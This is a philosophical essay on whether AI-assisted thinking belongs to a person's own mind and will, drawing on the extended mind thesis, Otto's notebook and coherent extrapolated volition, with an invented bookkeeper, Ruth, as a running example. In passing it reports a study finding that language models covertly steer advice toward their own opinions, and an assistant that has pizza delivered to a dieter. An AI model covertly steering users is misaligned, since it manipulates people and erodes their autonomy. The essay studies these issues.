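# The extended mind thesis and whether AI-assisted thinking belongs to a person's own will

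## The question and the ideas it rests on

The extended mind thesis is the claim that things outside the body can be literal parts of a person's mind when they play the right role in it. The philosophers Clark and Chalmers proposed it in 1998 in *The Extended Mind*, when the aids they were considering were notebooks, slide rules and pocket calculators. People now use AI assistants for much more than a notebook could do, including some of their judging and deliberating. Under some proposals, very advanced AI would act on what people would want if they knew more and had thought for longer. Such an AI would have to start from people as they are. If they already do part of their thinking through an assistant, someone has to decide which of the results count as their own.

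Ruth, an invented example, is a bookkeeper who keeps an AI assistant on her phone. It stores her appointments, and on Thursday morning it reminds her that she sees the dentist at three. She has two job offers, one from a large firm in another city and one, at lower pay, from a small firm ten minutes from her house. She pastes both offers into the assistant, and it recommends the large firm. She also disagrees with her brother about their father, who is ill. Her brother wants to keep from him how serious the illness is, and Ruth thinks this is wrong but can't quite say why. She asks the assistant for a letter to her brother, and it drafts one based on their father's right to know the facts of his own life. Ruth feels that this is exactly what she meant, and she sends it.

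It is easy to say that the appointment is hers. The letter is harder, and for more than one reason.

### Parts of a mind outside the head

Clark and Chalmers begin with the computer game Tetris, where a player must judge whether a falling shape will fit a gap. The player can rotate the shape mentally, which takes about 1,000 milliseconds, or press a button to rotate it on the screen, which takes about 300, including the time to select the button. Players often press the button to find out whether the shape fits at all, so pressing it is part of working out the answer. Clark and Chalmers then imagine a player with a neural implant that rotates shapes as fast as the button does. If the implant's rotation is part of the player's thinking, it is hard to see why the button's rotation is not, since the computation is the same and only its location differs. Philosophers call the general rule the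 parity principle, which holds that a process outside the head counts as cognitive if it would count as cognitive inside the head.

The thesis then extends from processes to mental states such as beliefs. Clark and Chalmers use the example of a man with Alzheimer's disease who keeps a notebook to work out the conditions for this, which are mainly constant use, easy access and automatic trust. Nearly all of the argument concerns memory and belief. Extended desire comes up once, in a parenthesis about a waiter who knows a regular customer's favourite meals, so applying the thesis to a person's will relies on a passing remark.

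*AI as IA* (2025), an overview of AI as an aid to human thinking, calls the thesis controversial. Clark still applies it to chatbots. In *Extending Minds with Generative AI* (2025), he holds that it is basic human nature to build hybrid thinking systems that include non-biological parts.

### What Fred decides and what Fred wants

A person's mind contains much that the person does not want, so finding out where Ruth's mind ends would not tell us what she wills. For that, we need to distinguish a person's decision from their volition, as the AI theorist Yudkowsky does in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004). In his example, Fred wants a diamond that is in one of two boxes. He guesses that it is in box A and asks for that box, but the diamond is in box B. Fred's decision is to take box A, while his volition, in Yudkowsky's sense, is for box B, because that is what he would choose if his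 mistake were corrected.

If a helper knows the diamond is in box B but hands Fred box A, the helper has done what Fred asked without helping him. Fred wanted box A only because he thought it held the diamond, so he will be disappointed and wish he had chosen otherwise. Yudkowsky lists several things a helper might do instead, including telling Fred, opening both boxes for him, handing him box B, and quietly moving the diamond into box A. These all respect Fred's volition in this one matter, but they leave him with very different understandings of what happened. If Fred looks into both boxes, he knows where the diamond was, whereas if the helper moves it, he believes he guessed right.

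The example is easy because the Fred who knows the answer is so close to the Fred who asked. Yudkowsky uses "distance" for how hard it would be to explain a volition to the person who is supposed to have it. At short distance, the person would readily agree once they heard the explanation. At medium distance, they would need long education and argument before it became obvious in retrospect. At long distance, their present self would find it incomprehensible. He warns that in everyday life a human helper should stop at the point of ready agreement, and should accept Fred's decision if he has heard the argument and still disagrees. His reason is that people are too unreliable at working out what others would want, and too fond of meddling for others' own good.

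Extrapolated volition is what a person would want if they knew more, considered more arguments and understood themselves better. *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, an entry in Arbital, an online reference work on AI alignment, gives the example of a friend who asks for orange juice when the refrigerator holds only lemonade. You bring lemonade because you think your friend would ask for it if they knew what was in the refrigerator. Coherent extrapolated volition, or CEV, is Yudkowsky's proposal that an advanced AI act on what people's extrapolated volitions agree on. The extrapolation base is the set of minds whose volitions the AI extrapolates. The entry argues for including all humans now alive and letting their extrapolated volitions decide whether animals or the dead should have a say.

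That argument is about which minds to include, and it takes each mind's boundaries for granted. When Yudkowsky describes what an AI would need to know about Fred, he mentions a complete readout of Fred's brain state or an approximate model of his mind. If the extended mind thesis is right, the two could differ, and a readout of Ruth's brain would miss her dental appointment. This is an inference from reading Yudkowsky alongside Clark and Chalmers, none of whom makes the connection. Omitting the appointment would hardly matter, but omitting or wrongly including the reasons she gave her brother might.

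### Handing over a task and handing over the judgement

Psychologists have two terms for what Ruth does with her phone. Cognitive offloading means giving a mental task to an outside aid while keeping control of the result. Risko and Gilbert's examples in *Cognitive Offloading* (2016) include tilting the head to look at a rotated picture and setting a phone reminder for an appointment. Cognitive surrender, a newer term from Shaw and Nave's *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (2026), means adopting an AI's output with minimal scrutiny, in place of one's own judgement.

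In offloading, the person keeps reasoning, hands off part of the work and incorporates the result into that reasoning. In surrender, the person has at most a brief intuitive reaction before adopting the AI's answer, and doesn't deliberate before or after. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026), a study of mathematics problems, uses this difference to interpret its findings. Calculators, spreadsheets and search engines made students faster without the loss of retained knowledge that the study documents for generative AI. On this account, students still did the reasoning when they used the older tools, but a chatbot can do that for them too.

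Ruth could offload her thinking or surrender it with the same job recommendation. She is offloading if she asks why the assistant gave so much weight to promotion, corrects its guess about rents and puts back the evenings with her father that it left out. If she just reads the first line and writes to the large firm, she has surrendered. In Shaw and Nave's experiments, people who consulted a chatbot followed its wrong answers about four times in five. Shaw and Nave do not regard surrender as always foolish, though, since deferring to a system with a better record can be sensible.

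They also suggest that people may come to believe that the AI's reasoning is their own, so Ruth's feeling that the letter says "exactly what she meant" is weak evidence that the reasoning was hers. *Belief Offloading in Human-AI Interaction* (Guingrich, Mehta and Bhatt, 2026) defines belief offloading in a way that allows for this. It occurs when someone holds a belief because of what an AI told them, reasons or acts on it, and continues to do so in later situations. A person can meet the first condition while feeling entirely autonomous, because it concerns how the belief came about, whether or not the person notices. In the paper's example, a newcomer to Cambridge asks a chatbot where to buy groceries, and it names Waitrose, a supermarket with a posh reputation. The newcomer keeps shopping there and in time comes to identify with its customers, although the newcomer's own beliefs might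 have led them to ALDI, which is cheaper.

### Three questions to put to every case

The following questions are for comparing cases. Each is based partly on the works above, though none of those works contains all of them.

1. Is the process part of the person's mind?
2. Would the person stand behind the output after reflection, knowing where it came from?
3. Would the output differ if the same person had used a different assistant?

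The answers don't conflict in the case of Ruth's appointment. She consults the calendar constantly and trusts it without thinking, so it is a good candidate for part of her memory. She would endorse the entry if asked, because she made the booking. Any other assistant would also have told her the appointment was on Thursday at three.

They diverge in the case of the letter. Suppose that Ruth uses the assistant for every difficult message and accepts its drafts as automatically as she accepts the calendar. Under the 1998 conditions, that habit counts in favour of calling the drafting part of her mind. *AI as IA* describes a sharper case, in which a man named Theodore carries a moral advice program everywhere and always accepts its advice without hesitation. A defender of the extended mind could argue that when the program reasons about ethics, Theodore is authentically reasoning too. Yet the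 same work holds that someone who could only repeat the device's rationale for a weighty choice would have failed to develop an important part of themselves. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) argues that users ought to check a language model's output, so a model used carefully fails the condition of automatic trust and is "consulted, not extended". If both points are right, Ruth's claim to the letter's moral argument as a product of her own mind grows stronger the less she examines it, which is a strange result.

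Whether something is part of a person's mind doesn't settle whether it belongs to their will, because people disown things that are in their own heads. Arbital describes someone who wants green shoes outlawed and believes that the wish comes from the goodness of their heart. If they saw a printout of their emotions, they would find a lot of bitterness towards people who wear green shoes, and they would change their mind. The bitterness was in their head all along, but it has no place in their extrapolated volition. A draft that counts as part of Ruth's extended mind can likewise have no place in hers.

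Whether it fails depends on what happens when she learns its history. Coming from outside her doesn't disqualify it by itself, since she presumably got most of her moral ideas from other people. But suppose she sees a second draft, from another assistant, that leaves out rights and says a secret would spoil the months the family has left. She might keep the first draft, or she might realise that the second is closer to what had been bothering her, and that the first felt like her own view because it arrived first and was well put. "Endorsement" can mean either her automatic acceptance on the day or this later judgement, but only the later judgement answers the question about reflection.

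A second assistant could well produce a different letter. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) gave twelve models from four companies more than 300,000 requests that each set two legitimate values against one another, and scored every response from 0 to 6 on how far it favoured each value. At least one pair of models disagreed significantly in over 220,000 of the scenarios. Claude models tended to put ethical responsibility first, Gemini models emotional depth, and OpenAI's models and Grok efficiency. The researchers designed the requests to force a conflict, so models would disagree less often in everyday use, and newer models have since replaced those twelve. Still, honesty against kindness towards a sick father is a conflict of this type. *Advising or Convincing?* (2026) reports that language models covertly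 steer advice towards their own opinions. Its test questions include moral dilemmas, such as whether to report fraud despite a confidentiality agreement, and points of etiquette that have no factual answer.

An output can still be a person's own even if a different assistant would have produced a different one. Ruth asked for the job recommendation only once, and Clark and Chalmers are much less willing to find a standing belief in a book that someone consults as a one-off. Another assistant might well have preferred the small firm. But if she goes through the reasons and finds that she cares about them, the choice can be hers, much as Fred's wish for box B is his even when somebody else has to tell him where the diamond is. Unlike Fred, who can open the box, Ruth has no fact to check that would settle the matter. This makes it harder to tell a good reason from a persuasive one, so her reflection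 matters more.

Agreement among assistants also does not prove that an output comes from the person. *Recognition Without Authorization* (2026) compared four models with the top-voted comments on a Reddit forum for relationship advice. On posts where all four models identified harm, the commenters' advice scored 0.64 on a measure of how far it leaned towards leaving the relationship, and the models' advice scored 0.39. Popular Reddit commenters are not a neutral standard, and the more cautious advice may sometimes be better. But a user who tried all four assistants could get the same cautious advice each time and mistake it for a fact about their situation or wishes. It would be safer to compare the assistants' answers with what the person says without any assistant, where that is still possible.

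It may not stay possible, because "the same person" is harder to hold fixed over ten years than for one letter. If Ruth swapped assistants this afternoon, she would receive a different draft. If she had used the other assistant since her thirties, she might have asked for a different letter, or seen nothing wrong with what her brother proposed.

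## Otto's notebook

Clark and Chalmers's thought experiment about belief involves two people who want to see the same exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art in New York. Inga hears about it from a friend, thinks for a moment, remembers that the museum is on 53rd Street, and walks there. Otto hears about it too, but he has Alzheimer's disease and can't rely on his memory. He carries a notebook everywhere, writes down new information, and looks it up when he needs it. He finds the 53rd Street address in his notebook and walks there.

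Inga believed the museum was on 53rd Street even before she thought about it. Philosophers call this a standing belief, as opposed to an occurrent belief, which a person has consciously in mind. Most of a person's beliefs at any moment are standing beliefs. Clark and Chalmers argue that Otto also had his belief before he opened the notebook. The natural explanation of Inga's walk is that she wanted to see the exhibition and believed the museum was on 53rd Street, and they think the same explanation fits Otto.

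### The argument in steps

Gertler's *The Narrow Mind* rejects their conclusion but reconstructs the argument in a form that shows where an opponent can disagree. Here is a slightly shortened version.

1. The entries in Otto's notebook play the same part in explaining his behaviour and conscious thoughts as standing beliefs in his brain do.
2. Standing beliefs in Otto's brain are mental states of his.
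3. Anything that plays the same explanatory part as one of a person's mental states is itself a mental state of that person.
4. So the entries are mental states of Otto's.
5. Anything that contains some of a person's mental states is part of that person's mind.
6. So the notebook is part of Otto's mind, which extends beyond his body.

Steps 4 and 6 follow from the rest, so an opponent has to reject step 1, 2, 3 or 5.

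A common objection to step 1 is that, before he looks, Otto believes only that the address is in his notebook. In *Memento's Revenge*, Clark calls this the "Otto 2-step" and points out that Inga could be described the same way. She would believe that her memory holds the address, consult it, and only then come to believe that the museum is on 53rd Street. Nobody describes her like that, because she simply uses her memory and has no particular beliefs about it. Otto has relied on the notebook for so long that he simply uses it too. If we gave him an extra belief about the notebook, we would have to include it when explaining almost everything he does.

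Clark and Chalmers regard the other differences between Otto and Inga as shallow. Someone could steal Otto's notebook, but a surgeon could tamper with Inga's brain, or she could drink too much. Otto can't read his notes in the shower, but Inga doesn't lose her beliefs when she falls asleep. Otto finds the address by looking at his notebook, but the Terminator, in the film, recalls information by seeing it on a display, and it is still his memory. Clark and Chalmers also imagine a Twin Otto who once wrote down 51st Street by mistake and so will walk there. If the argument is right, he and Otto have different beliefs about where the museum is, although nothing inside their bodies differs.

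Clark and Chalmers argue that people ought to use the word "belief" in this wider way because it groups together things that explain action in the same way. They do not claim that people ordinarily use the word like this. The thesis is therefore partly a recommendation about how to classify things, and a classification that works well for explaining where Otto walks might work less well for finding out what he wants.

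### Four conditions, one of them in doubt

Not every written record is part of somebody's mind. Clark and Chalmers list four features of Otto's case that make them confident about it:

- **Constant use.** Otto rarely acts without consulting the notebook where it would be relevant.
- **Ready access.** He can get at the information without difficulty.
- **Automatic endorsement.** He accepts an entry as soon as he finds it.
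- **Past endorsement.** He consciously accepted the information at some earlier time, and it is in the notebook for that reason.

Clark and Chalmers are unsure whether a person must have consciously endorsed something in the past to believe it now. Someone might acquire a belief through subliminal perception or memory tampering without ever having consciously accepted it. The requirement also fits awkwardly with the rest of their theory, because it concerns a belief's history, and they think belief should depend mostly on the role the information plays now. In a footnote, they consider dropping the requirement, or keeping some role for history as long as the present matters more.

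Dropping the requirement of past conscious endorsement leads to an absurd result. Rupert (2004), in *Challenges to the Hypothesis of Extended Cognition*, imagines Otto with a telephone and access to directory assistance. The operator is always available, Otto can call easily, and he automatically accepts any number the operator gives him. By the three remaining conditions, Otto already believes the correct number of every person in the directory, including strangers he has never heard of. Requiring past endorsement would prevent this result, because Otto has never consciously considered those numbers. But Rupert thinks that keeping the requirement undermines the thesis, because the notebook's status would then depend on an earlier conscious act inside Otto's head, and the thesis was meant to stop giving the inside of the head special treatment.

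When Clark restated the conditions in *Memento's Revenge*, he listed only constant use, ready access and automatic endorsement. He says mobile access to Google would fail the endorsement condition, because people don't automatically endorse what they find there. That condition doesn't obviously exclude directory assistance, since hardly anyone checks a phone number before dialling it. It also makes the answer depend on the user's habits, so someone who stopped checking what they found online would come closer to having it as part of their mind.

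Clark and Chalmers leave open whether Otto believes information that somebody else has slipped into his notebook. Suppose a neighbour imitates Otto's handwriting and changes the museum's address to 51st Street. If an entry can count as Otto's belief without his having endorsed it in the past, the neighbour has given him a new belief. Otherwise, the neighbour has only corrupted the notebook, and Otto will be misled when he uses it.

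### Being connected to a mind and being part of it

Adams and Aizawa open *Defending the Bounds of Cognition* with a joke about why the pencil thought that 2 + 2 = 4. Clark's answer, as they see it, is that the pencil was coupled to the mathematician. They accuse him of inferring that an object is part of a mind from the fact that it interacts closely with one, and they call this the coupling-constitution fallacy. The neurons that lead to a muscle interact closely with it but are not part of it. If a person carried a rock everywhere, used it a lot and trusted it implicitly, it wouldn't follow that the rock was part of their memory.

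Adams and Aizawa judge whether an object is part of a person's mind by the kind of process that goes on in the object itself. They propose that cognitive processes must involve non-derived content, which is meaning that doesn't depend on a social convention. The words in Otto's notebook mean something only because of the conventions of English, while Inga's brain states need no such convention. They also argue that brains process information on different principles from tools. Human memory, for instance, tends to favour the first and last items on a list, and a notebook doesn't. They add that tools differ too much from one another for one science to cover them all. Adams and Aizawa concede that psychology has no well-established theory of what makes a process cognitive, and they don't think that extended minds are impossible. In *Why the Mind Is Still in the Head*, they call their position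 "contingent intracranialism", the view that human cognition happens to stay inside the skull.

In *Coupling, Constitution and the Cognitive Kind*, his reply to Adams and Aizawa, Clark jokes that a neuron in a monkey's brain thought there was a spiral pattern in front of it because it was coupled to the monkey. A single neuron doesn't think, but it can still be part of the monkey's thinking, so a notebook's inability to think by itself is no reason to exclude it from Otto's mind. On meaning, Clark imagines Martians who store pictures of printed text in their heads and read them later. The words in those pictures get their meaning by convention, yet nobody would deny that the pictures are part of the Martians' memory.

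In *Cognitive Spread*, Zed Adams (not Aizawa's co-author, Fred Adams) and Maher also defend the argument against the charge of fallacy. They point out that close interaction is only one step in the argument. The next step is that the notebook does the same job as something everyone accepts as part of a mind. The pencil does no such job, because the mathematician works out that 2 + 2 = 4 in her head before writing it down. When somebody multiplies 49,885,320 by 12,534,959 on paper, however, the position of the digits on the page is part of how they reach the answer.

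The argument therefore doesn't commit the simple fallacy, but there is still a real disagreement about step 3, over how alike two things must be to play "the same part". Otto's notebook entries stay as he wrote them, while biological memory reorganises what it stores and mixes it with later experience. Clark accepts this and concedes that information stored in public space probably never works in quite the same way as information stored in the brain. He and Chalmers favour a coarse standard, which requires only that the person typically trusts the information and that it guides their choices, reasoning and behaviour in roughly the usual ways. Clark says he can't see how to argue further with someone whose intuitions differ.

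Adams and Maher would also require that the coupled system as a whole take responsibility for the meaning of its states, which involves a kind of self-criticism. They point out that a bungee jumper and the cord are tightly coupled, yet none of the jumper's thinking spreads into the cord. This requirement is easy to combine with automatic endorsement of an address, because Otto would presumably correct the entry if he got to 53rd Street and found no museum. It is harder to combine with automatic endorsement of a judgement, such as what to tell a sick parent, because a mistake may not show itself so clearly.

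### Otto's brother and Elsa's demon

Gertler rejects step 2, the claim that standing beliefs in the brain are mental states. Many people would consider this the safest premise. On her view, only occurrent states are strictly mental, so Inga's stored belief is not part of her mind, just as Otto's notebook is not part of his.

One argument for this is that the notebook affects where Otto walks only by giving him the conscious belief that the museum is on 53rd Street. If that belief stays the same, the notebook's contents make no further difference to where he walks. For example, if Twin Otto, whose notebook has the wrong address, misread his own handwriting as "53rd", he would walk to the same place as Otto.

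Gertler also appeals to introspection, since people seem to have a way of knowing their own minds that others lack. Suppose that Otto has a twin brother, Ingo, who also has Alzheimer's disease. They share one notebook, and each trusts the other's entries as much as his own. If the notebook contains Otto's beliefs, it also contains Ingo's, and the two minds overlap. Otto can then learn what Ingo believes the same way he learns what he believes himself, by reading. Both brothers must also make the same assumption about the notebook's role in Otto's life when they read it to learn what Otto believes. If someone replaced the notebook for an hour with a copy that put the museum on 51st Street, and Otto consulted the copy to learn what he believes, he would get it wrong.

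Clark answers a similar objection by saying that private access may just be a fact about how human memory happens to work. If scientists could occasionally tap into his stored memories, the memories would still be his. This seems right when the shared information is an address. Overlapping minds are a bigger problem when the brothers disagree, since one notebook can hardly serve as the standing wishes of two people who want different things.

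In another of Gertler's examples, which bears more directly on the will, an evil demon controls Elsa's thoughts and makes her believe whatever it likes. The demon is always at work, and Elsa receives its beliefs without effort and cannot avoid them, so Gertler holds that her case meets the conditions of constant use, ready access and automatic endorsement. To cover past endorsement, Gertler adds that Elsa once mistook the demon for a virtuous creature and willingly let it decide what she should believe. The conditions would then make the demon part of Elsa's mind. But if Elsa wonders whether a demon controls her thoughts, she is surely wondering about something outside herself.

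The example only loosely meets two of the conditions. Otto could withdraw his automatic endorsement, and Clark says that if Otto noticed someone interfering with the notebook and became cautious, it would stop being part of his mind. Elsa has no way to become cautious. Clark and Chalmers's condition of past endorsement requires that the person consciously accepted the information itself, and Elsa gave only a general permission. Read as they wrote it, this condition excludes the demon, which is a reason to keep it. Clark's remark about caution helps less if Otto never notices the interference.

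Clark and Chalmers anticipate a problem with Gertler's own view. If only occurrent states belong to the mind, the self becomes a bundle of passing thoughts with nothing to join them. Gertler compares these thoughts to cars from one factory, which form a group because of where they were made, although the factory isn't a car. A person's conscious states could belong together in the same way, because one organism produces them. Even if this explains what unites the self, Gertler's view is a poor starting point for thinking about volition, since a person's lasting wishes are mostly not in mind at any given moment. Ruth, the bookkeeper with the sick father, still wants to spend time with him while she is reconciling accounts.

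### The organism and its props

Rupert accepts that people rely on their surroundings heavily and in unexpected ways. He calls this embedded cognition and contrasts it with extended cognition, in which the surroundings are literally part of the thinking. The philosopher Wheeler explains the contrast with a jigsaw puzzle. If solving it were extended cognition, the pieces would be among the physical things that make up the thinking, in the same sense as neurons, while on the embedded view they only help with it.

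In one of Rupert's examples, a man wants to speak to his best friend, who is the only other easily visible living thing in the room. He can find her with a quick look for signs of life, without comparing everything around him to a detailed mental picture of her. A psychologist has to consider the room to understand how he finds her, but that doesn't make the room part of his mind. Similarly, a historian has to know about the German economy of the 1920s to understand the German invasion of Poland, but that economy was not part of the invasion.

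Otto's notebook could likewise be indispensable for understanding Otto and still be a tool he uses rather than part of his mind. Rupert holds that cognition belongs to the organism, an integrated system that persists while the external aids it uses change. If every important interaction with the environment created a new thinking system, there would be a great many of them, some lasting only moments. Because the embedded account keeps the familiar boundary between organism and environment, he argues that scientists should prefer it unless the extended account explains something more.

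Clark and Chalmers considered a similar view in 1998, using the name "Naked Mind" for the package of abilities a person can bring to any task in any place. They agree that this package is worth studying. But they argue that if people could plug extra short-term memory into their brains, it would be part of their thinking for as long as it was plugged in, even if they had only just plugged it in. They think that reliability is what matters, and Otto's notebook is about as reliable as his memory would have been. Both sides also claim to have the simpler theory, Clark and Chalmers because they don't have to mention the notebook in every explanation of what Otto does, and Rupert because he doesn't have to count the notebook as part of Otto.

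For many purposes it makes no difference who is right. On either view, anyone who wanted to predict what Otto will do, or help him do it, would have to read the notebook. Presumably, so would an AI trying to extrapolate his volition. The choice between the views matters more when somebody alters the notebook, or when it contains something other than facts.

### From beliefs to wants

The notebook contains Otto's belief about the museum's address, but his desire to see the exhibition is in his head. Clark and Chalmers explain his walk to the museum by combining the belief and the desire. In Gertler's retelling, Otto's notes also remind him that he is going to the museum. This would put something like an intention in the notebook, but the argument doesn't use it.

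Clark and Chalmers also ask whether one person's mind could extend into another's, and they see no reason why not, given a high degree of trust, reliance and accessibility. In an unusually interdependent couple, one partner could do for the other what the notebook does for Otto. An earlier draft includes a real couple they found in the *New York Times*. The basketball coach John Wooden rarely remembered names, so his wife Nell, who rarely forgot them, recognised people for him in crowded lobbies at the college championships. A secretary, an accountant or a collaborator might also embody some of a person's beliefs, as might a waiter, whom Clark and Chalmers mention in a passing remark about extended desire.

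The waiter's case is ambiguous, though. If the waiter remembers that the customer likes the lamb, he is storing a fact about the customer, who still has to want lamb tonight. It looks more like desire if the customer asks for "the usual" and the waiter fills in the order from memory. Even then, the customer formed the preference himself by eating there. If the waiter instead brought a new dish that he expected the customer to enjoy, he would be guessing at a preference or helping to create one. An accountant might both store facts for a client, such as how much tax the client owes, and help shape the client's preferences by advising him on how to spend the rest of his money.

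Clark and Chalmers come closest to a case of judging in a footnote in the draft, about a patient who always defers to his doctor in deciding what to do about a disease. They ask whether, by their argument, the patient might have extended beliefs about the disease, and answer "Perhaps so". They don't discuss whether it matters that a doctor who works out a diagnosis is doing much more than Nell Wooden did in the lobby.

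If the notebook holds some of Otto's beliefs, then the notebook is part of Otto. Clark and Chalmers mention, only as a possibility, that interfering with someone's surroundings may sometimes matter morally in the same way as interfering with their person. Tearing out pages would then be closer to injuring Otto than to damaging his property. Someone who agreed with Rupert could also think it gravely wrong to destroy what a man with Alzheimer's disease depends on, just as it would be to take a wheelchair from someone who can't walk.

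The case is harder when somebody adds a wish to the notebook. Suppose the neighbour leaves the museum's address alone and writes, in Otto's hand, "I have decided to give my piano to the man next door." Otto reads it, accepts it as he does every other entry, and gives the piano away. If constant use, ready access and automatic endorsement were enough to make a desire his own, the neighbour would have changed what Otto wanted, and Otto would have acted on his own will. Most people would say that the neighbour had tricked him into giving the piano away. Clark and Chalmers do not discuss such a case, but it suggests that an entry in a notebook can count as someone's wish only if that person endorsed it in the past, whether or not the same is true of beliefs.

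### Keeping to a decision

*Procrastination and the Extended Will* (Heath and Anderson 2009) applies the idea directly to the will, but in the sense of self-control, which is narrower than wanting. People often form an intention after careful thought, fail to act on it when the time comes, and then regret the failure. They procrastinate, for example, when they put off something unpleasant even though they know the delay will make it worse and have reason to expect that they will regret it. Someone who leaves dishes in the sink overnight usually knows that they will be harder to clean in the morning.

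They model the problem with hyperbolic discounting, in which people give greatly exaggerated weight to delays in the near future. In the afternoon, a person would rather wash up straight after dinner than scrape plates the next day. After dinner they would rather leave it, and by morning they wish they had washed up. Because the person does what they prefer at each moment, explaining the mistake to them may not help much.

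Heath and Anderson suspect that willpower in the usual sense plays a smaller part in overcoming procrastination than people think. Much of what looks like willpower comes from arranging one's life to need less of it, which they call distributed willpower. Someone who means to run every morning can put their running shoes in front of the coffee maker, where they will see them before settling down with the newspaper. The architect Gerrit Rietveld put a fold-down desk with pens and postage beside the front door of a house he designed in 1924, so that Frau Schröder could answer letters as soon as she opened them. Other arrangements create obstacles to distraction, such as a program that locks its user out of the web for hours at a time. People also enlist one another. Deadlines often work even when everyone knows they are artificial, and Ulysses ordered his sailors to tie him to the mast and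 ignore whatever he told them afterwards.

The sailors, unlike Otto's notebook, act against what Ulysses wants at the time. They serve his will only because he gave the order beforehand, so past endorsement is essential here. In Heath and Anderson's cases of self-control, a person makes a decision and then gets help keeping to it. Anderson's later note, *Extended will, procrastination, and executive autonomy* (2013), connects this with executive autonomy, the ability to carry out intentions that one has autonomously chosen. The extended will can increase that ability without determining what the person chooses.

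It isn't always clear which of a person's conflicting choices should be supported. Heath and Anderson cite a study by Christensen-Szalanski of women who decided before labour to do without pain relief. Most of them reversed the decision after active labour began, and almost all of those returned to their original view within three months of the birth. Judged by how long it lasted, the preference for no pain relief was the real one. But Heath and Anderson remark that one might easily side with the preference during labour, because only then did the women fully appreciate the value of pain relief. A midwife who held a woman to her earlier decision would be treating her like Ulysses, and it is far from obvious that this would respect her volition. Under Yudkowsky's test, what matters is what she would want if she knew more, and she arguably knew more about the pain while she was in it.

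Otto's case is strongest for things he has already settled. He learned the address, wrote it down and can find it again, so by Clark's coarse standard we can reasonably say he knew it all along. A wish could work the same way if he recorded it when he had it. An entry such as "see the exhibition before it closes" would preserve the desire after he had forgotten the conversation that prompted it. But the notebook plays no part in weighing the exhibition against an afternoon at home. Paper can be part of working out a multiplication, and the Tetris button can be part of fitting a shape, but the answers to those problems don't depend on what anyone wants. None of these philosophers gives Otto a notebook that uses his old entries to work out what he would probably like to do next and adds it in his own handwriting.

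## A personal AI assistant as part of its user's mind

An AI assistant with access to its user's notes comes close to being such a notebook. Smart, Clowes and Clark (2025) examined a simpler system in *ChatGPT, extended*. They gave a language model a searchable store of Clark's publications, called the result Digital Andy, and asked whether the model and the store formed an extended system, as Otto and his notebook are supposed to.

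### How Digital Andy answers a question

A language model writes by predicting likely text, using numerical settings that it acquired in training. Developers who want it to know one philosopher's work well can train it further on that work, which changes the settings. Alternatively, they can leave the settings alone and supply relevant passages with each question. This is retrieval-augmented generation, and Smart and colleagues used it as follows:

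1. They collected 58 publications by Clark, about 980,000 words in all, and cut them into pieces. One version of the store holds 7,931 paragraphs and another holds 1,086 longer sections.
2. A separate model converted each piece into a list of 1,536 numbers, which gives the piece a position in an abstract space. Pieces with similar meanings lie close together.
3. When someone types a question into the Digital Andy app, the app obtains a position for the question in the same way and finds the nearest pieces, either 20 paragraphs or five sections.
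4. The app combines those pieces and the question in one prompt, adds an instruction to use the retrieved information, and sends the prompt to the language model.
5. The model, which has also received a request to answer as Andy Clark, writes a reply, and the app displays it.

They tried 20 questions in December 2023 on a version of GPT-3.5, now long out of date. Without the store, and with only the usual instruction to be a helpful assistant, the model answered "Who is Otto?" by describing the Germanic origins of the name. With the store, it identified him as the man with the notebook. On another question, the paragraph version found that Clark has a cat called Lolo, but the section version missed this because the position of a long passage tends to reflect its details less precisely.

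The researchers switched the store off but still asked the model to answer as Clark. To their surprise, it still answered correctly about Otto, presumably because he appeared in its training data.

### Who opens the notebook

Here the candidate for an extended mind is the language model itself, with the database as its notebook. Smart and colleagues see two obstacles. The first is that the model already holds some of what the database contains, whereas Otto can't find 53rd Street without his notebook. They don't think this matters much, because someone who could multiply 777 by 999 in their head may still use pen and paper, and the paper is still part of the calculation. The overlap would matter only if the model didn't use what the app retrieved, and its answers suggest that it did. On one topic, the model made the connection to Clark's work on prediction only when the database was on.

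The other obstacle, which is harder to remove, is that the app searches the database before the model receives anything, whereas Otto himself decides to open his notebook. Since every exchange begins and ends with the app, one could just as reasonably call the model part of the app's extended system. The paper concludes that Digital Andy is not an extended system, though a footnote attributes this view to Smart and adds that he and his co-authors don't all agree on how much the point matters. A better candidate would be a model that estimates whether it can answer well unaided and starts a search if it can't. Chatbots that search the web without being explicitly told to already do something similar.

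With a personal assistant, the user is the one whose mind might be extended, and the assistant plays the role of Otto's notebook. If Ruth asks what the doctor said about her father in March, she starts the search, just as Otto does. If the assistant brings it up unasked, it is more like a helper who fetches things for Otto, and Smart and colleagues think his mind might still be extended if the helper anticipated his needs. In *The Ethics of the Extended Mind*, Clowes, Smart and Heersmink illustrate a drawback of such help with someone who goes on a diet while their assistant, based on their past behaviour, keeps showing them takeaway offers and even has a pizza delivered. An assistant that anticipates what its user wants has to rely on what they wanted before, even when, like this dieter, they are trying to change what they want.

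### Ruth's assistant and the four conditions

Suppose Ruth's assistant holds three years of her notes and conversations and retrieves from them roughly as Digital Andy does. It easily meets the condition of constant use, and it mostly meets the condition of ready access, since her phone is always with her. But as the trouble with Lolo shows, the assistant can fail to retrieve an entry it has stored, whereas Otto can at least leaf through his notebook to look for one. Bye and Kuhlmann (2026) add in *The Epistemic Politics of AI Anthropomorphism* that memory features preserve a model of the user rather than the working conversation. When a conversation grows too long, the provider closes it or replaces the earlier part with a summary. If Ruth spent an hour weighing the job in the other city, the summary might include her conclusion without the doubts she raised along the way.

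Only some of what the assistant produces meets the past-endorsement criterion. Ruth's note of what the doctor said meets it because she wrote the note. But the assistant might also tell her, "You have always put honesty first in your family." That sentence could draw on a dozen of her notes and still be something she has never written or thought. Otto's notebook would contain such a sentence only if the neighbour had written it there.

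Ruth's contribution to an answer would be hard to separate from the rest. Digital Andy combines retrieved passages with whatever the model learned in training, and for some questions either source would have been enough. So an answer may not be Ruth's even if all the notes behind it are. Dropping the requirement of past endorsement, as Clark and Chalmers considered doing, would make little difference for a notebook no one has tampered with, but with an assistant it would count every fluent sentence the model generates about her as one of her beliefs.

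That leaves automatic endorsement. Ruth treats her dental appointment this way, and it would be odd if she didn't.

### Trusting it and checking it

Ruth would be unwise to endorse everything else automatically, since *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* identifies automatic endorsement as the main way teams of people and AI go wrong. Yet checking what the assistant produces counts against it being part of her mind. It would therefore be part of her mind only on her worst days, when she comes home exhausted and sends a draft without reading it.

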